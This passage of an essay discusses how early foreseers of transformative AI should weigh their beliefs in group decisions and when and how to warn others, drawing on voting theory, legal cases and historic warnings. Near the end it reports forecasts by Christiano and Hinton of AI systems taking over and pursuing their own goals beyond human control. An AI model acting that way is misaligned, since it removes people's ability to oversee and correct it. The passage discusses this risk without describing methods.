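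The engineer can still test a rule by imagining that he doesn't know his place. Harsanyi thinks a moral judgement requires a serious effort to do this, because in real life people often know quite well where they stand. In the essay, uncertainty was supposed to make this effort unnecessary, but early foreseers still have to make it. This gives them another reason to tell others what they expect. If the engineer shares his evidence with someone who thinks her place is safe, she can start to doubt it, and the two can discuss the rules on more equal terms.

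## Weighing the foreseers' beliefs in a collective decision

When people still disagree after sharing all their evidence, somebody has to decide. According to the second half of the objection from unequal knowledge, early foreseers are not entitled to decide for others even if they are right. If they do understand what is coming better than most people, how much say should that give them over laws and policies that bind everyone?

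### When a crowd is more reliable than an expert

Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who thought that knowledge was accelerating, also worked out when a group is likely to be right. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter must be equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. They must vote sincerely, and their judgements must be independent, so that learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about another. A larger group is then more likely to find the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, it is:

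P(majority is right) = Σ [n! / (h!(n − h)!)] × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), adding up every h from (n + 1)/2 to n

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A foreseer who is right 90% of the time would be right less often than that majority. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

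Even well-informed people may be less than 50% likely to be right about AI. Both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought each of the four AI advances that took place was unlikely, so a majority vote would probably have been wrong on all four. Four questions that all turned out the same way are a small sample, but they show that we can't take for granted Condorcet's condition that each voter is more likely than not to be right.

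The wording of the question also affects how likely a majority is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a panel voting on whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if that is the true figure, the evidence probably fits neighbouring figures just as well, so most members will reject it. A vote on whether transformative AI will arrive in 2029 has the same problem. People could do better on a broader question, such as whether it will arrive within twenty years.

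A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their judgments independent, because they have still read the same news and learned the same concepts, and a misleading report can fool them all at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) allow for this and prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. If the shared evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time and to the wrong one otherwise, even a million voters will be right only 80% of the time. This is a good reason to listen to foreseers with private information, since one person with evidence from elsewhere can add far more to what a group knows than another thousand readers of the same newspapers.

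### How many votes a foreseer is worth

Condorcet's theorem treats all voters as equally competent, whereas foreseers think they are more competent than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, prove that a group of independent voters is most likely to be right if each vote has this weight:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, a "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A "no" from someone who is right 60% of the time divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five such "no" answers divide the odds by about 7.6, leaving "yes" slightly ahead, and six divide them by about 11.4, putting "no" ahead. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a group can add up weights as it would add up votes.

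| Right this often | Odds | Weight (log to base 10) | Outweighs this many people who are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | None |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.18 | None (one such person is an equal match) |
| 75% | 3 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 99% | 99 | 2.00 | 11 |

Someone who is right 99% of the time deserves a great deal of attention, but twelve ordinary judges who independently disagree should still outvote them. Weaker judges are also useful even if they seldom decide the outcome. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best members alone. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

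The theorem also assumes both answers are equally likely at the start. If the chance of an upheaval starts at 10%, a prediction of one from a person who is right 90% of the time raises it only to 50%.

To use such weights, a group must know how competent its members are. Shapley and Grofman suggest looking at people's past predictions, or asking experts to rate one another and combining the ratings. For transformative AI, the records are short and mixed. Mutual rating would work badly, because foreseers who read one another's posts would probably give one another high marks, and so would a circle of sceptics. Suppose a group thinks there is one chance in four that a self-declared foreseer is right 90% of the time, and three in four that she is right only half the time. The group should then expect her to be right 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60% of the time and give her exactly one ordinary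 vote, even though she may know that she deserves five.

The foreseers' combined weight falls further if they rely on the same sources. Ten independent foreseers who were each right 75% of the time would outweigh 27 people who were each right 60% of the time. If all ten rely on one report and always reach the same conclusion, they have the weight of one foreseer and outweigh only two of those people. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a bloc as a single voter. The same correction applies to members of the public who all repeat one columnist's doubts.

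*One person, one weight* raises the democratic worry that weights based on skill may give a competent minority too much power. In the group of five, the two experts overrule the other three whenever they agree with each other. The worry is smaller in a large electorate, where Shapley and Grofman expect simple majority rule to be close to the best rule.

### Condorcet's remedy

Condorcet believed he could see an enormous change coming. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argues that Condorcet was the first person to model an intelligence explosion mathematically, using his jury theorem. In this model, better-informed voters make better collective decisions, which lead to better schools and medicine, which produce more voters, and better-informed ones. Condorcet set out the history behind this in a sketch he wrote while hiding from the Terror,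 but he died in prison in 1794 before he could add the proofs he had planned.

Prasad reads much of Condorcet's politics as an attempt to make the theorem's conditions hold. Condorcet wanted schooling for everyone, and pointed out that an ordinary school-leaver of the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. He wanted everyone to vote, regardless of race, class or sex. He proposed voting by post instead of in large meetings, so that people would think for themselves rather than follow factions. He also thought that everyone had a right to honesty, and that deception was acceptable only if it was likely to reduce deception and error in the long run.

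Prasad's *Back to the Future* builds a modern version in which a group votes on one statement after another. Its members become more competent when the majority is right and less competent when it is wrong. Prasad concludes that their expected competence approaches certainty if they start above one half, no single mistake takes them below it, and they learn enough from each vote to keep their progress from stalling. Prasad concedes that real voters are not equally competent, fully independent or always honest. The model is more useful for identifying what a group could improve than for forecasting how well it will decide.

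The list implies that an early foreseer has a duty to raise other people's competence, and it gives a reason to prefer this to replacing their judgement. If 101 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. A foreseer who is right 90% of the time would do better by deciding for them. But if she can teach them enough to be right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, which is more often than she is.

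This works only if they learn to judge the evidence for themselves. If they just adopt her conclusion, the group will be right 90% of the time, as often as she is, and nobody will catch her mistakes. She should therefore give them her evidence along with the best objections to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that deliberation usually improves people's judgement by widening the range of sources they draw on, but can also spread misleading evidence or turn one person into a bad opinion leader.

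If transformative AI is two years away, an electorate may not learn enough in time, and the argument for educating it gets weaker as the date gets closer. Foreseers will be more tempted to act alone, but the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for whoever most overrates an act to be the one who does it, also gets stronger.

### Agreement that depends on a disagreement

People who disagree about the future may still all prefer one option to another. Under the Pareto principle, which economists and philosophers often assume, society should then prefer that option too. Philippe Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that such agreement can be worthless.

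Imagine that the engineer and his neighbour each own some shares in a chip maker and some government bonds, a mixture that keeps them comfortable whatever AI does. They consider swapping all his bonds for all her shares. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, the shares will soar and the bonds will become worthless, and if it doesn't, the opposite will happen. Whoever ends up with the right asset gains 1 unit of wellbeing, and the other is ruined and loses 3. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive, and she thinks there is a 10% chance. They expect to gain:

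Engineer: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2

Neighbour: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

Both welcome the swap, although it is certain to ruin one of them and together they lose 2 units whatever happens. He wants the swap only if the chance is above 75%, and she wants it only if the chance is below 25%, so they could not both want it if they shared the same belief. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Their reasons for the swap contradict each other, and their agreement gives an observer no further reason to endorse it.

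Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't argue that anyone should stop it. Likewise, two adults may be free to make the swap, but a government would be wrong to cite their consent as evidence that such trades benefit people.

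Spurious unanimity also occurs in politics. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who all support a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Something similar could happen with a law that gave a government sweeping emergency powers over AI companies. Foreseers might support it because they expected ministers to use the powers soon, and sceptics might support it as a harmless gesture. A foreseer who knows the sceptics' reason should tell them that she expects ministers to use the powers, because otherwise they would be voting for the law without agreeing to its use.

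### Why no formula settles it

Perhaps a group could avoid such traps by combining its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one scale, then choosing the option that scores best. This would also suggest an attractive division of labour, in which foreseers had extra influence over the probabilities and everyone had an equal say about the values.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, prove that a group must copy one member's beliefs if it meets four conditions: its beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, it accepts any belief they all share, and it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. Mongin describes a related theorem about an outside observer who tries to be coherent and to respect everyone's shared preferences. Depending on how strictly the observer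 applies the Pareto principle, the result is either a kind of dictatorship or a contradiction.

In the swap, the conflict arises when an observer averages the two probabilities to get 45% and then adds up the two people's expected wellbeing. The total is a loss of 2 units, so the observer rejects a swap that both of them want. Adopting the engineer's 80% doesn't resolve the conflict. The neighbour's expected loss is then 2.2 units, so the observer could endorse the swap only by counting the engineer's wellbeing more than eleven times as heavily as the neighbour's.

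Letting society remain undecided about some choices does not help much either. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that when people's values are diverse enough, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must ignore somebody unless everyone finds the same probabilities most plausible. A slight difference in those probabilities is enough, so the problem would affect even the members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts differ.

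The main solution is to drop the Pareto principle where agreement depends on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues require society to follow unanimous judgements only about options whose probabilities everybody agrees on. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of people's probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. A society that follows this rule rejects the swap, but still favours any policy that leaves everyone better off whichever forecast comes true. The theorem does not fix the weights, so a group could, with good reason, give more weight to foreseers' probabilities.

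Averaging can also lose information that people have. In an example of Mongin's, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing what the other drew. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball assumes that the other drew a black one, and says odd. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and their shared answer is wrong, even though each reasoned well. Employees of two rival AI companies could be in this position if each saw one warning sign and took it for an isolated fault.

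*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls such cases complementary ignorance and notes that a geometric average of beliefs avoids the problem. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also uses a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities where the usual method adds them, so that the group also revises its beliefs correctly when new evidence arrives. For the engineer and his neighbour, the geometric average is 40% instead of 45%. But if one member is certain that transformative AI will never come, the group's probability is zero, however much the others know.

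*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) offers a third repair, which keeps every combination of probabilities that people find plausible. A group using it could reject the swap, which does harm at any probability, but would often stay undecided about policies whose value depends on who is right.

These methods all start from people's conclusions, but a group usually does better to learn the reasons for them. In the urn example, the error disappears once the two people tell each other their answers, because each can then work out what the other saw. Foreseers with private evidence therefore help a group more by sharing that evidence than by having their opinions given more weight.

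### Being right and being in charge

Even a perfect way of weighing beliefs would not show that the people with the best beliefs should rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from "I know better" to "I should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the patient can still refuse it.

Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to giving them more power because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and because people who are ruled by others deserve reasons for it. A foreseer might reply that majority rule also puts her under the power of others, who she thinks have not understood the danger. But giving everyone one vote does not imply that anyone's judgement is better than anyone else's, so it needs less justification.

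Jason Brennan argues for the other side in *Against Democracy*. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The jury wrongs the defendant, even if the court chose the jurors fairly, because people who hold power over others owe them competent decisions. Brennan thinks most voters are too badly informed to meet this standard, and he takes seriously epistocracy, in which better-informed citizens have more political power, for example through extra votes for people who pass a test.

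Brennan's argument is strong for AI, because an ignorant policy could harm many people who never voted for it. But a competence test would be hard to design. One based on forecasting records in 2022 would have favoured the superforecasters, who turned out to be worse than the domain experts at predicting AI. A test of technical knowledge would favour people who work in AI, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Estlund raises a related worry that educated voters may share unidentified biases that do more harm than their education does good.

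Foreseeing when AI will arrive is also different from knowing what to do about it. Whether to accept a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for new medicines, or the loss of many people's jobs in exchange for lower prices, depends partly on values. Condorcet thought that moral claims, too, could be more or less probable, so a large group might discover moral truths that no individual could be sure of. That would be another reason to include many people in the decision. And if there are no moral truths to discover, foreseers can't have expertise in them.

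Democracies give power to experts such as central bankers and judges. But a central banker has authority over interest rates because a government appointed her under a law that it can change, so an economist with better judgement but no appointment has no such authority. Early foreseers can likewise seek influence by advising officials, standing for election or asking legislators to create an expert body, but until they hold office they have only their own votes and any trust they earn.

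### Who counts, and who does the counting

If foreseers leave a decision to society to avoid imposing their own views, somebody still has to set up the decision. Seth Baum (2020) makes this point in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* about proposals to have AI systems follow the combined ethical views of society. Baum argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on who has standing (whose views count), how anyone measures those views, and how they combine them. People must make these choices before the process starts.

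The same choices arise when a government or a group of foreseers asks the public about AI. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and can't vote, although they would probably live with transformative AI the longest. Future generations can't vote either, and they could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Baum also considers whether AI systems should have standing. If they did, anyone who could make enough copies of a system could outvote humanity.

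Measuring how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones is just as uncertain. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates ranged from minus 6% a year, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not caring about the future at all. Some of the variation came from the researchers' methods. A government that wanted to know whether its citizens would accept risks now for benefits in thirty years could therefore get a different answer by choosing a different method.

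Combining the views can be difficult even when everybody has stated them clearly, as Condorcet discovered. Suppose an assembly contains three equal groups with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Halt AI | Slow it | Continue |
| Group 2 | Slow it | Continue | Halt AI |
| Group 3 | Continue | Halt AI | Slow it |

(The third group thinks that slowing down would give up the benefits without removing the danger.) Two-thirds of the assembly prefer a halt to slowing down, two-thirds prefer slowing down to continuing, and two-thirds prefer continuing to a halt. If the assembly votes between two options and then between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

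Early foreseers are unusually likely to have this kind of influence, because they write the first surveys and draft the first bills before other people are paying attention. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways to abuse it, such as giving standing only to allies or asking loaded questions. Baum's definition of manipulation is broad enough to include honest teaching, since teaching also changes what people value. Baum argues that separating good influence from bad requires an ethical standard that does not come from the group's combined views. A reasonable standard for foreseers is whether they would be content for the people they are influencing to know exactly how they are doing it. Someone who organises a public consultation on AI could meet this standard by publishing the choices behind the consultation and asking people who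 doubt the forecast to help make them.

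## Deciding whether, whom and how to warn

Warning others is the gentlest way for people who foresee transformative AI early to influence a collective decision, but it can still help the wrong people or make a later warning less trusted. The pharmacist and the engineer must each decide whether to speak publicly, whom to address, how sure to sound, what to recommend, and when to repeat or withdraw the warning.

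### What the law requires

Under English and American common law, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown has usually broken no law. Many European countries and a few American states punish people who refuse to help when they easily could, though Vermont's maximum fine is only $100.

The main exception is for special relationships, such as those between parents and children or hotels and guests. The California Supreme Court extended this exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her in 1969.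 The court held that a therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient creates a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her.

Psychiatrists had objected that they cannot reliably predict violence. The court replied that it required ordinary professional skill, not perfect predictions, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. But in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a youth who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn without an identifiable victim, partly because it doubted that a general warning would have made anyone much safer.

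The case of a person who foresees transformative AI is closer to *Thompson* than to *Tarasoff*, because the danger threatens nobody in particular. Unlike the pharmacist, the engineer at least has a relationship with the source of the danger, though he may also have promised to keep his employer's secrets.

She may have a moral duty to warn even though the law doesn't impose one, since legislators have practical reasons for keeping legal duties narrow, including the risk that a duty will backfire. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients confided less or therapists avoided treating dangerous patients. This is only one statistical study, but it fits the worry that a heavy duty to warn discourages people from finding out what they would have to warn about.

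### Telling a few people or telling everyone

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried both secrecy and persuasion. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy, and he later assigned his patent on the idea to the British navy to keep it secret. After German chemists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing results that might help someone build a bomb. A group in Paris published anyway, and within days physicists in Germany were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

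Secrecy worked better the following year, when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer.

Szilard chose to warn President Franklin Roosevelt. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had drafted, telling Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic bombs and suggesting that America start its own nuclear programme. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in October. Szilard was a refugee whom few politicians had heard of, so he needed Einstein's name and Sachs's access to get a hearing. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the full bomb project started only about three years later, and largely for other reasons.

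By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and Szilard was trying to restrain the project. He circulated a petition asking President Truman to let Japan accept or refuse stated terms of surrender before America used atomic bombs. Seventy scientists signed it, but it never reached Truman, and the government kept it classified for more than a decade. Because the whole project was secret, Szilard couldn't turn to the public when his private appeal failed.

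The person who receives a private warning decides what to do with it. Szilard wanted protection from a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one, and America used its own against Japan. Similarly, a minister told in confidence that AI will soon decide the balance of power may respond by spending more on building it.

Szilard's experience is a poor guide to AI in some respects. Hardly anyone else had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, whereas anybody can now read forecasts of transformative AI, so someone who foresees it and stays silent about the general danger isn't keeping it secret. Szilard could also describe the physical process he feared. And since America would probably have built the bomb without his letter, we can learn little from the episode about what a warning to a head of state can achieve.

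Still, it suggests looking for an audience that will listen, can do something useful and is unlikely to misuse the information. For the pharmacist, that audience is her sister, who trusts her and has to decide about a student loan this year. The engineer might do more good by talking to a regulator. Speaking privately first lets listeners raise objections before the warner has a public position to defend. But a private warning is not enough when the public would bear the danger and the officials who know about it would rather say nothing.

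### How sure to sound

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, went public almost at once. In June 1974 they published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that these gases would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The paper attracted little attention until September, when they held a press conference and called for an end to the release of CFCs.

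DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the theory for years, and some people in the aerosol trade suggested that Soviet intelligence was behind the campaign.

Rowland and Molina were confident about the chemistry but much less confident about how much ozone would be lost. In 1976 they themselves reported that some of the chlorine might be locked up in a compound called chlorine nitrate, which lowered the expected loss and helped their critics. The US National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual ozone loss went from about 7% that year to more than 16% in 1979, then down to 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Nobody had predicted this hole, and chlorine nitrate turned out to be part of the explanation. Governments signed a treaty to limit CFCs in 1987, and Rowland and Molina shared a Nobel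 Prize in 1995.

If they had staked their credibility on the 7% figure alone, they would have looked wrong several times in eleven years. Someone who foresees transformative AI can likewise state separate levels of confidence for the direction, speed and scale of the change, so that a wrong date does not discredit the rest.

Their request was also proportionate to their evidence. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and because spray cans could use other propellants, the ban would have done little harm even if the theory had been wrong.

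Rowland and Molina were right about CFCs, but that doesn't make vindication likely for people who warn about AI. Chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, and the few companies that made most of the CFCs could sell substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for AI that provides the same benefits without the danger, and nobody can test how a system will behave before it exists. Rowland and Molina, like most of the people whose warnings Clarke and Eddy's book describes, are also remembered because they were right.

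### Giving advice that people can use

In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) recounts that Giuliani made two false forecasts and that, by his own account, officials forbade him on 30 March to make any more public statements. One of his warnings was about Sulmona, a different town, so evacuating the place he named would not have saved people in L'Aquila from the earthquake that followed.

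The next day a government commission of scientists met in the city. They thought a major earthquake was unlikely but did not rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil-protection official, told television viewers that there was "no danger". He also said, wrongly, that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, and he agreed when a journalist suggested having a glass of wine.

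On the night of 5 April, after a stronger tremor, the surgeon Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and daughter whether to sleep outside, as his father had always made the family do. The official assurances persuaded him to stay inside. The earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. and killed more than 300 people, including his wife and daughter.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. Thousands of scientists protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The prosecutor agreed, but accused the commission of giving people incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information about the risk. When a court convicted all seven in 2012, Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict* defended the judgment as one about poor communication, not poor science. An appeal court cleared the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence.

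The commission could have given people useful information without predicting anything. Hall cites a study of three other earthquake-prone parts of Italy, which found that a medium-sized shock during a series of tremors comes before a major earthquake about 2% of the time, so an alert after every such shock would be false 98% of the time. Emptying a city of 70,000 people fifty times for each real earthquake would make little sense. But a family that slept in the car after each shock would spend about fifty uncomfortable nights for every major earthquake it escaped, and many families would accept that. The commission could also have reminded residents which kinds of building were likely to collapse.

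The pharmacist can choose her advice in the same way. She doesn't know when AI will be able to do most translation, but her sister could borrow less, or pick a course that combines languages with another skill. Neither choice would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

The L'Aquila case suggests that sceptics need to be careful too. A well-known expert who assures the public that AI poses no danger is giving advice, and some listeners will rely on it when making plans. But the case does not show that private citizens must warn people about AI, because the defendants were state advisers with legal duties. Seismologists could also calculate their 2% figure from earlier tremors, and there is no such record for transformative AI. Finally, a warning may lead an AI company to speed up or slow down, but it cannot change when an earthquake happens.

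### Repeating a warning or taking it back

Anyone who warns about unlikely dangers cannot avoid false alarms. Even if the 2% figure had justified every alert in L'Aquila, the chance that the first ten were all false would have been 82%, and people might reasonably have stopped listening long before the eleventh.

Researchers have measured the effect of false alarms most carefully for tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between places, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes missed them in 1996, and found that the first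 false alarm had made little difference to who left for the second storm.

The hurricane result may be due to residents seeing on television that the storm was real and had turned aside. A near miss harms a warner's reputation less than a danger that never seemed to exist. In experiments on weather decisions, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found in 2015 that false alarms made people somewhat less likely to follow advice, but that giving them the probability of bad weather improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

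These studies concern dangers most people have seen and official forecasters who issue many warnings. People who warn about AI have no common forecasting office, and a listener who remembers that "the AI people" were wrong may not tell a careful group from a careless one. Someone who exaggerates can therefore damage the credibility of those who do not.

Repeating a warning makes sense when the evidence has changed or a new audience has a decision to make. Repeating it every month in stronger language makes it look more certain without giving anyone a reason to believe it. A warner can make a later retraction easier by saying at the start what would count against the forecast, and should address any retraction to the people who heard the warning. If the pharmacist changes her mind after her sister has given up a place at university, a correction on a blog her sister never reads is not enough.

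### When a warning helps to create the danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for risks that arise from spreading true information. One kind comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one already in print. Early warnings about AI seem to have drawn attention in this way.

In 2010 the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, and later that year they helped found OpenAI. OpenAI staff who worried about safety later left to start Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an investor alarmed by Yudkowsky's writings, led Anthropic's first large funding round. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested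 in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic. Computers and neural networks were improving anyway, so somebody would probably have founded similar companies a little later. But so many founders and funders gave worry about AI as a reason that the whole pattern is hard to dismiss. Yudkowsky argued that AI could become enormously powerful and that it could be fatal, and people could believe the first claim while thinking they could deal with the danger.

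This argument is stronger against warning investors in 2010 than against warning the public in 2026. Everyone who might build advanced AI has now heard that it could be powerful, so the pharmacist can't give them the idea. The remaining danger is mostly in revealing specifics, such as an unpublished training method or a way around a safeguard. An engineer who finds one should tell the people who can fix it and leave instructions for using it out of any public warning.

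Warnings can also serve as advertising, because saying that a product might end civilisation implies that it is powerful, which attracts some investors. Altman asked the US Senate for an AI licensing agency in May 2023, signed a statement about human extinction two weeks later and went on building AI. Critics suspected him of promoting OpenAI and of wanting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Such motives are difficult to prove, because someone who sincerely thought that rivals would be more reckless might have done the same.

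A warner's requests are easier to examine. A call for all companies to stop, including the warner's own, is a poor way to promote that company. A call for more money or authority for the warner deserves more suspicion, though it may still be right. People outside the industry can also profit from alarm, for instance by selling books or newsletters. The pharmacist has nothing to sell, which is one of her few advantages over better-informed people.

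### Waiting for everyone to agree

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that the danger from AI will never become obvious, although many people who see the risks would prefer to wait until it does. He thought a fire alarm mainly lets people know that everyone else has heard it too, so that nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected no equivalent for AI, because experts would be able to dispute every sign of danger until very late. Two years before he helped to achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away, so outsiders had little chance of seeing it coming.

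Yudkowsky drew on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in questionnaires in a room and then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups, or 38%. If each student had behaved as people did when alone, the chance of at least one report in a group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

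The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their worry, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that the others know something reassuring. Yudkowsky suggests a test for telling this apart from real doubt. Someone may believe there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but find this too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everybody else believed the same and thought it right to act. If acting then feels much easier, they were worried about looking foolish.

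Later research broadly supports the finding that people help less in groups. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, describes a review of 56 comparisons. In 48 of them, people helped more often when alone, at a rate of about 75% compared with less than 53% in groups. But the effect depends on who the others are. In one experiment, Manchester United supporters were more likely to help an injured jogger in a United shirt than one in a Liverpool shirt, but the difference disappeared when researchers encouraged them to think of themselves as football fans in general.

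Evidence from real emergencies can be more encouraging. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. A bigger crowd can be more likely to include someone who helps, even if each person in it is less likely to help. Fights are also easy to recognise, whereas the evidence about AI is more ambiguous, like smoke that might be steam.

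In *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck*, Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that they need an alarm. People often ignore real fire alarms, and they usually escape danger because worry builds gradually in a group, as one person mentions a smell and another goes to look. She points out that no single event made everyone worry about the ozone layer. One reader objected that gradual worry had not prevented the Chernobyl accident or the COVID-19 pandemic. Grace does not deny that the process can be too slow, as those failures show.

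Events since then fit parts of both views. Over a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a warning, so concern built up gradually, as Grace would expect. But the median expert in a spring 2026 survey still put AGI at 2050, and no event has produced general agreement, so waiting for such an event is a bad plan.

The smoke experiment also gives the pharmacist a reason to speak even though her evidence is public. If her colleagues are hiding the same worry, they will learn something from hearing hers. In a circle where everyone seems alarmed, someone with doubts may hide them for the same reason. An engineer whose friends all expect superintelligence next year could help them by admitting that he is unsure.

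### Public warnings about AI since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton signed this statement too, as did people as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry.

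The most specific prominent warning so far came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the evenings of 9 to 11 November 2026. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) advertised them to the general public. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he opened by claiming a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk even within six to twelve months. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

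*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's description of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and neither ordinary people nor Donald Trump could stop them. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

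| Warning | Probability of disaster | Deadline | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None given | None given | Make the risk a global priority |
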